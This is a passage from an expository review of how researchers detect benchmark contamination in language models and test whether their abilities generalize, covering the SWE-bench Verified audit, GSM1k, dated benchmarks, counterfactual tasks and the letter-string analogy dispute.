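A more rigorous test uses the order of the questions. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole benchmark file in its published order and in, say, 99 random shuffles. The questions could usually appear in any order, so if the model has not seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable of the hundred. *Excess Separability* describes this as the most statistically careful of the methods that do not need the training data, but the test detects only the file as a whole. It misses paraphrases, copies in another format, and questions that reached the model one at a time.

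Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure the probability a model assigns to the text of a benchmark item, then measure it again with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. The extra item usually helps the model predict unfamiliar text, but it tends to disrupt recall of memorized text and make that text less probable. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose probability falls. On models with public training data, this score separated the data sets used in training from later ones almost perfectly. However, training on similar material also raises the score, so a high score does not prove that the model saw the test itself. It may only show that the model has specialized in that kind of test.

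The order test and the extra-example test require the probability that the model assigns to each token, which companies do not always reveal. Anyone who can chat with a model can instead ask it what it has memorized.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI did this on a large scale for a benchmark it had helped create. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real fixes to twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers select 500 sound tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it soon became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

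For every task, OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the task's ID, description, official repair and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get another model to output what it had memorized about the task, changing its approach as it went. The targets were GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the target produced, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its prompts. Staff then reviewed the strongest cases by hand, and OpenAI published one of them for each target.

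The Gemini example is the most convincing. The prompt contained only the project's name followed by a number. Nobody could derive the fault or its repair from that, but Gemini described both, including the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

GPT-5.2 had more help, since the prompt quoted most of a one-line description saying that the program should not query the database when the username is missing. The model proposed stopping early if either the username or the password is missing. The official repair has the same condition, though the prompt had not mentioned the password. OpenAI calls the model's answer the exact repair, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines above the step that looks for the username under another name, while the official repair puts them below it. The model's placement would lock out some legitimate users. The answer looks like an imperfect memory,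 and GPT-5.2 itself labeled it approximate.

Claude quoted word for word a programmer's comment and the code beneath it. The official fix deletes those lines, so they are in the old version of the project, which every model receives at the start of the task. The quotation proves that Claude had seen the project's code, but remembering those lines would give it little advantage in the test.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. Its report gives no figure for the proportion of tasks affected or the resulting rise in scores.

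Other evidence came from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting named "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a setting of this name was "maybe" added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, a detail from the published release notes. Its success counted as evidence of exposure rather than ability, because even an excellent programmer would probably have failed without inside knowledge.

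Such tasks were more common than OpenAI had thought. It audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that a solver would have to guess. In another 18.8%, the tests required work that the description did not mention, such as fixing two other bugs that the original programmer had repaired at the same time. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

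OpenAI had picked the 138 problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model without inside knowledge fails nearly all of these, it can score at most about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have reflected what models remembered or how well they guessed the testers' preferences.

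OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of recall, but it withdrew the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests accept incomplete repairs.

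### Writing a twin of the benchmark

Testing a model on new questions avoids the need to reconstruct what it has seen. OpenAI published GSM8k, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and others have copied it widely since. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 new problems written by people without help from language models. A model that had memorized GSM8k should do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k.

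The comparison works only if GSM8k and GSM1k are equally hard. The GSM1k writers saw three GSM8k problems as examples and had to match the number of steps in the solution. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched as well. When they showed people four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both.

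Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A twin detects whether a model depends on having seen particular questions, either as exact copies or rewordings, but not whether it was trained on the type of task, because a model that has practiced thousands of grade-school word problems will do equally well on both sets. A twin is also expensive, and its questions do not stay secret. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025, and to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies running them.

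### Using dates

Dated questions are a cheaper alternative. A model cannot have trained on a problem published after its cut-off, the date when the developer finished collecting training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) gathers problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces and records when each one appeared, so testers can compare a model's results before and after its cut-off. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o's results fell at its official cut-off in November 2023. LiveBench later used regularly replaced questions to test other subjects.

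A lower score on problems published after a model's cut-off suggests that the model had seen the earlier ones, but it may also mean that the problems got harder. In LiveCodeBench, scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems and stayed fairly level on AtCoder. Perhaps people post more LeetCode solutions online, or perhaps LeetCode's problems changed. To separate these explanations, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses control models with cut-offs later than every problem. These models could have seen all the problems, so any decline in their scores must come from the problems themselves. Their scores did decline, because later contests are harder. After correcting for this, the study estimated that one DeepSeek model with a July 2024 cut-off had an advantage of about five points on the earlier problems. But it found larger jumps when it used false cut-offs in April or May, so it did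 not claim to have detected contamination.

A score that doesn't fall after the training cut-off doesn't prove that the model never saw the source either, because having seen it may not have helped with that sort of question. *Test of Time* used a language model to write 1,643 difficult questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. The eight models tested did on average 2.2 points *better* on papers from after their cut-offs. It also tested three models on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the summaries of papers in the same collection, and these models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse after the cut-off. In a similar experiment with an older set of papers, three other models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse. Rewriting LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions also removed the fall in scores on that benchmark. So a model may have read a paper and gain from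 it only when the question repeats the paper's wording.

Comparing dates also stops working once models are trained on data from after a benchmark's release. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench ends in April 2025, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, was still using it in September 2026. For a model whose training data runs into 2026, all of those problems predate the training cutoff. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to sort twelve models into those that could and could not have seen each of eleven benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, none of the models was old enough to serve as a clean comparison.

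### Training on duplicates on purpose

Finding a duplicate in the training data does not show how it affected the score, so Spiesberger and colleagues added duplicates deliberately. They split each of three benchmarks into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on duplicates of the items in one half. They then tested it on the original items from both the "seen" and "unseen" halves. Some runs used exact copies and others used semantic duplicates. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions that Olmo 3 was trained on.

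One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries that its makers generated from trees of facts about means, motive and opportunity. A semantic duplicate tells a new story based on the same tree. For ZebraLogic the researchers reworded the puzzles, and for MBPP they paraphrased the exercises and wrote different programs to solve them. They also gave the model a related benchmark as a control, to see whether any improvement extended to it.

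| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, new story from the same tree | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
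| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the mysteries that the model had not met in any form, and stored answers cannot explain the gain on those. The researchers call this *shallow generalization*, meaning that the gain extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A duplicate of one mystery is only a practice question for an unseen one, so the experiment is largely about training on the type of task. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Paraphrases barely helped with ZebraLogic, and exact copies of MBPP exercises helped mostly with those same exercises.

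To check whether duplicates mattered, rather than just similar topics, the team also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the passages in its own data that were closest to the test items without duplicating them. This brought no substantial gain. The comparison is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3's data contains nothing much like a MuSR mystery, so even the closest passages gave no practice in the format. New mysteries built from new trees would have been a better comparison.

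These runs used a high concentration of duplicates, so the team repeated the MuSR experiment at what it considers a natural rate. For MBPP, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training passages were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 passages. The team therefore made four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries and put these 500 items into a training set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on unseen mysteries than a version trained on clean data. Two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. On the half of the mysteries that had duplicates in the training set, the gains were 13 to 17 points.

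It is debatable whether this rate is natural, because it comes from elementary programming exercises, which are very common, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Giving every seen mystery four duplicates also made murder mysteries 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The results for the Qwen models are more reliable, because their gains had already appeared by the fifth pass and their clean versions also improved.

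The evidence that the generalization was shallow is weaker than the evidence that scores rose. The control for MuSR was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, and a test that hard for the model may not show a real improvement in reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is closely related to it and within the model's ability. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which looks like an ordinary improvement in programming. The researchers acknowledge that their controls are imperfect. They consider benchmark gains real but partly shallow, and they warn against reading the study as a debunking of language models.

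### When the model has seen the answer but does not need it

A student who has read a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational may also be able to work one out alone. Finding the proof in the student's textbook therefore does not show that the student depends on it. To show that, one would have to know how the student would have done without the book.

Some models have seen benchmark questions in training without much effect on their scores. Olmo 3 had about half of ZebraLogic in its training data, but its score rose only from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage that used this data. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8k problems in the mathematical model's training data, yet it did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k. By contrast, Math-Shepherd did much worse on GSM1k, although it showed little sign of having memorized the text of GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a scoring program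 used to train it had passed on the correct lines of reasoning. They add that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

They also considered why the strongest models showed no drop. Either the models' developers had been more careful with the data, or the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need what they had memorized. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

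An experiment can measure the effect of exposure directly. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, half of them database queries and half short Python programs. Each task had a missing piece with four possible values. Only a private table showed which value was right, and nobody could infer it from the task. For each kind of task, Singh fine-tuned two versions of each of two models, training one version on the table's entries for half of the tasks and the other on the entries for the rest. For every task, each model therefore had one version that had seen the answer and one that had not, and the task itself was equally hard for both.

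Exposure raised accuracy 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The effect persisted when Singh reworded the tasks or changed the names and structure of the data, though the structural change lowered the average gain from 6.3 points to 4.0. These gains are modest, given that each answer had appeared 64 times in the training set and a model could beat chance only by remembering it. A model that has seen an answer many times may still be unable to use it. Because Singh made the answers impossible to derive, the experiment doesn't measure how much exposure adds when a model could also work out the answer.

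For existing models, researchers have to estimate what the score would have been without contamination. Xiao and Cheng compared models' scores on original questions and on paraphrases of them, after checking the method on 74 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The gap between the two scores was 18.7 points larger for models trained on the test questions than for a clean model. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such difference. The method failed to detect models trained on the paraphrases themselves, and only a third set of entirely new questions exposed them.

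Across 47 public models, the ranking on paraphrases was almost identical to the ranking on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination therefore seems to have had little effect on which of these models scored higher. This is reassuring for a buyer choosing between them, but much less so for someone who wants to know whether any of them can do the task, since all the scores may be too high. The paraphrases also keep the same type of task, so specialized practice would raise both scores equally.

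Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, try to block memorized shortcuts while the model answers. They make small changes to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, using a less contaminated model as a guide. They report that this removes much of the effect of contamination and does little harm to performance on clean questions. But the method requires access to the model's internals and a cleaner model.

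Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, alter the question in ways a person would ignore and measure how sharply the answers get worse, on the idea that memorized answers break down suddenly. They tested eight programming models on 19 benchmarks, including two that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. On both, the answers showed low sensitivity to the changes. The scores were 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of software faults, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other benchmarks for program repair, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have generalized from the leaked material. Low sensitivity could also mean that a model did badly on the original questions, so its answers had little room to get worse. The researchers point out that high sensitivity is ambiguous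 too, since a model may fail on the altered question because it never learned enough about the subject.

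## Does the ability survive when the task is changed?

A new benchmark written to match an existing one keeps the task's usual conditions, so a method that works only under those conditions will still pass. To catch such a method, researchers use a counterfactual variant, which is a familiar task with one usual assumption changed so that the same procedure gives a different answer.

The standard example is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 and 2 make nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The 2, the 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so one writes another 0 and carries again, which gives 100. Someone who understands column addition only has to change when to carry, while a system that has stored the results of base-10 sums will answer 89. Testers have to avoid sums such as 21 + 34, which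 is 55 in both bases.

### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) changed 11 tasks in this way and gave both versions to four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. A model might fail in base 9 only because it didn't understand the instruction, so the researchers added a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, such as 20 after 18. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step.

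| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a Python program outputs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
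| Completing a trio in the card game SET | A different rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | The compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

The other models also did worse on most of the altered tasks, though their scores usually stayed above chance. GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 is well above chance, since a random guess at a sum is almost never right. Its chess score is much worse than it looks, because half of the openings in the test were legal and guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4 could identify where the swapped pieces stood but could hardly tell a legal opening from an illegal one.

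GPT-4 also did better when the changed condition was more common. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. When asked for guitar chords in altered tunings, it did best with "drop D", a common alternative among guitarists. So unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and the size of a drop depends partly on how much the training data contains about the variant.

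Wu and colleagues then put worked examples of base-9 sums into the prompt. GPT-4's score rose to 48.1% with one example and 88.4% with sixteen, against 99.9% in base 10. The researchers stress the remaining gap. But sixteen sums are not much to learn a new procedure from, so GPT-4 probably already knew most of it and had failed to apply it. The SET results suggest the same. GPT-4 completed 61% of the altered trios when told to think step by step, but only 21% without that instruction.

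### Planning without meaningful names

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks to reach a goal. Researchers write it in a formal language with names for actions, such as "stack", and for facts, such as "on-table". Mystery Blocksworld replaces these names with uninformative ones but keeps every rule and solution. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

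Language models did use them. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), models before autumn 2024 solved barely a few percent of the 600 Mystery problems, which involve only three to five blocks. o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that it solved 37.3% on a version with freshly randomized names.

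For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They then made a second version of each task by replacing every name with a random string. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner they tried, solved 234 tasks in each version with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

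| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 64% of tasks that were both disguised and much harder than those on which earlier models scored close to zero. It solved 14 fewer tasks when they were disguised, but that drop may be partly luck, because counts like these vary. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

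Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it regularly recognized four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone. For example, it identified a grid on which something pushes something else as the puzzle game Sokoban. For these domains it may have drawn on solutions from its training. If that explained its success, it should have done much worse on the four domains it never recognized. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group after the disguise, going from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Its reasoning was much longer on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens, so it still needed much less reasoning when the names were meaningful.

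In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the vocabulary of Blocksworld a little at a time. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more badly formed actions and more actions that were impossible at that point in the plan. Some of the loss therefore comes from mishandling unfamiliar symbols rather than from not knowing how to plan.

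### New numbers in old word problems

GSM-Symbolic makes a milder change. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the grade-school problems in GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, so that a question about Ana's 6 boxes of pens might become one about Tom's 7 boxes. The rules of arithmetic and the method of solution stay the same, so nearly any pupil who can solve the original can solve the variant. Yet the researchers reported in 2024 that accuracy declined across 25 models, and they took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. A harder version added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't, which cut accuracy by up to 65%.

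The milder result has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all small and downloadable, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original problems, although the original paper had denied any significant increase. When they corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. One model, Phi-2, showed no significant drop once it could write a short program to do the calculation, so it had presumably set the problem up correctly but made arithmetic errors. Only two models behaved as if they were mainly repeating learned patterns.

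This reanalysis does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 80 right has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a real drop of three or four points could easily go undetected. The shared decline of nearly all the models in the first study is also weak evidence, because they all answered the same questions. If the new numbers made those questions slightly harder, every model would probably score lower.

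Newer models cope better with changes to the task, but not perfectly. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 questions and found that stronger models coped with most changes of wording and format. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the text contained irrelevant material. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested a mix of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5. Average accuracy fell by 1% to 14%, depending on the set of variants, and fell most when the researchers combined several kinds of alteration.

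Frontier models can still lose accuracy on harder mathematics when a problem is rewritten without changing its answer. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples based on olympiad-style problems. Experts made some of the edits to exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. The examples show that weak spots exist, but because the organizers were looking for them, they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would hit one.

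### When the right answer is an unlikely one

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues kept the task and its rules the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should be better at producing common strings than rare ones, even when the task gives no reason for a difference. Decoding a shift cipher is one such task. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding it only requires shifting every letter back, regardless of what the message means.

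The meaning of a coded message affected how well GPT-4 decoded it. One test sentence decodes to "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", where most people would expect "thinking". Decoding letter by letter gives "thanking", but a system that relies on probability may change it to "thinking". GPT-4 sometimes replaced the whole message with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do".

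The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1. The model decoded 92% of messages when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when it was highly improbable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones. The same pattern appeared when o1 translated from Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped articles with the words before them. It often did better than earlier models. Training a model to reason had weakened its dependence on familiar answers without removing it. The paper tested only the first reasoning model, and later ones may have improved as much on these tasks as they did at planning.

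People who post demonstrations rarely think about this effect. Someone who tests a model on a cipher will naturally encode a proverb or a line from a film, which is the kind of message the model does best on.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Most of these studies compare one familiar version with one altered version. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used chess positions at three levels of familiarity, with 500 at each level. The familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. To create less familiar ones, the researchers made ten random legal moves for each side from the start of the game and discarded any position that was in the database. For the least familiar, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random,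 which makes these positions very unlikely to be in any model's training data.

The researchers asked each model for the best move, with its reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the less familiar ones and 51.6% of the random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions. The researchers regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position, and a player who has learned them should be able to follow them in an unfamiliar one.

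This is persuasive up to a point. The rules are the same, but they are harder to apply on a board of scattered pieces, because the side to move is more often in check, which makes most moves illegal. The models also read each position as a line of code rather than seeing a board, and no people took the test for comparison. Some of Claude's failures were formatting errors. Unreadable answers counted as illegal moves, and they made up 14.4% of all its answers and nearly half of its failures. The overall pattern still held with a second notation for the moves.

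Pleiss and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, but their conclusion goes further than their data. They scored each move by how much advantage it lost, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's average loss to 12 in familiar positions and 299 in random ones. Because the ratio between these losses rose from about 16 to about 25, they suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. But the difference shrank from roughly 800 centipawns to fewer than 300. An average of 299 also means that at most 30% of the moves in random positions were illegal, compared with at least 70% before. A model that had only stored familiar positions could not have improved so much by reasoning for longer. The fairer conclusion is that GPT-5 can apply the rules to unfamiliar positions, though slowly and unreliably,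 and that it plays familiar ones far better.

### The dispute over letter strings

Douglas Hofstadter devised letter puzzles to study how people see analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave new puzzles of this kind to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. The psychologists concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without any training for it.

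Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have learned from web pages that discuss letter-string puzzles. They invented an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and changed the puzzles so that the solver had to skip a letter. For example, if x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r should change to t n j a. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six types. It did about as well as before on the other two, which involve deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, and don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet. Webb had expected people to find the altered puzzles much harder too, but 121 students did consistently well.

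Hodel and West had changed the alphabet and the size of the step together, and their test of whether GPT-3 understood the new alphabet was easy to pass. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested three GPT models and 263 people. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about as well on strange alphabets as on the normal one. GPT-4 averaged 45% and got worse as the alphabet became stranger. On more complicated puzzles, people and models differed less. With one extra twist, people averaged 36% and GPT-3 33%, and people did much worse with symbols too.

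The same study altered another of Webb's tests, a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell missing. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4 scored 79%, close to its 81% with digits. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random cell, its score fell to 48%, while people's scores rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could easily identify where the gap was. Perhaps it was good at continuing a pattern from left to right but poor at filling a gap in the middle, at least when the prompt required an immediate answer. A researcher who had tried only one of these changes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the ability survives alteration.

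The original team, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because skipping a letter in an unfamiliar alphabet requires counting positions in a list, which language models do badly. So they tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to look up the positions of the letters, and it worked out the analogies itself. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people and usually explained the rule correctly, whereas without code it did clearly worse than people.

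This reply refutes the idea that GPT-4 could only repeat puzzles from the web. It is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the code. The plain version had to answer without explanation, while the other could reason at length first. Testing a third version that could reason first but had no code would have separated the two effects. Difficulty with counting also explains only part of the earlier results. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles often require just the next letter, and their comprehension check showed that the models could usually name it. The claim of "about as well" also rests on 120 puzzles, too few to rule out a modest difference.

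Webb and colleagues published the reply in *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025. By then, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) had repeated the original experiments with Mixtral, a downloadable model, and confirmed the result for the digit grids. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, another downloadable model, also does worse the further the alphabet departs from the usual order. Webb also worked on *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025), a study of what happens inside such models. Language models process text in a series of layers. In the models studied, early layers turned the items of a pattern into abstract variables based on how the items were related, middle layers continued the pattern using those variables, and late layers retrieved the item that the next variable stood for. This mechanism could in principle handle any alphabet,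 but finding it in these models does not show that GPT-4 used it on these puzzles.

The two sides now mostly agree on the facts. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on unfamiliar alphabets when they had to answer immediately, and GPT-4 did well when it had time and could run code. The two sides still disagree about whether needing such help counts against the ability, which is the old question of competence versus performance. Giving a reasoning model newly shuffled alphabets and no ability to run code would be a better test than anything either side tried.

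### What a drop is evidence for

A lower score on an altered task doesn't show that a model lacks a general ability if the altered task is also harder, and it often is. Wu and colleagues admit that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that musicians who play a tune in a new key often recall it in the old one first, which adds a step. As a rough illustration, suppose a model solves 90% of the usual problems and 45% of the altered ones. If both sets are equally hard, half of its success on the usual problems depended on their form. But if the altered problems are hard enough that a solver with a fully general method would fall from 90% to 60%, only a quarter of the model's success depended on the usual form, because 45 is three quarters of 60.

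Human scores give some idea of how much harder a changed task is. People did slightly better when the gap in the digit grid moved, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain GPT-4's drop. They did much worse on the more complicated puzzles with symbols, so a similar drop in a model isn't evidence of a special weakness. The comparison is imperfect because people and language models find different things difficult; for example, people can run a finger along a shuffled alphabet, which GPT-4 could not do.

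Altered tasks also become less useful as tests over time. Mystery Blocksworld and GSM-Symbolic are public, so newer models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) raises this possibility for its own results and recommends unpublished variants. Researchers can easily generate new random names or shuffle another alphabet, but a developer could train a model on thousands of shuffled alphabets, and shuffling would then be a familiar type of task.

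If a model passes the comprehension check but drops to guessing on a variant that is no harder, its earlier success very probably depended on the usual form of the task. It may have memorized individual answers, or it may have learned a real procedure with one setting fixed, such as always carrying at ten. The drop alone can't show which. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. For example, answers GPT-4 gives without reasoning first are poor evidence about a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering.

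A partial drop, which is the usual result, supports a claim of limited or unreliable ability. If the remaining success is well above chance and the variant was not in the training data, a partial drop also rules out the view that the model has only stored answers to the original questions. Averages can mislead. GPT-3 failed almost completely on four types of Hodel and West's puzzles and did well on two, but its overall score would suggest that it half understood them.

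If performance does not drop after the change, the ability extends at least as far as the change, provided the test could expose a system that lacked it. The renamed planning tasks could, because renaming reduced GPT-4.1's successes to zero and DeepSeek-R1's by two fifths. New names in a grade-school problem are no longer much of a test for strong models. A model can also pass by recognizing the disguised task and translating it back into the familiar one, as Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done with Sokoban. This takes skill, as it does when mathematicians reduce a new problem to a solved one, but it works only if there is a familiar problem to translate back to.

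## Can models combine known parts in ways they were not trained on?

Besides changing a rule, we can test how far an ability extends by keeping the rules the same and asking the model for a combination of familiar parts that it has not seen before. Compositional generalization means handling such combinations correctly after learning each part separately. People do this all the time. Someone who has just learned what "photobomb" means can immediately understand "she photobombed him twice and then apologized". Long before chatbots existed, researchers were debating whether neural networks can do the same.

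### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

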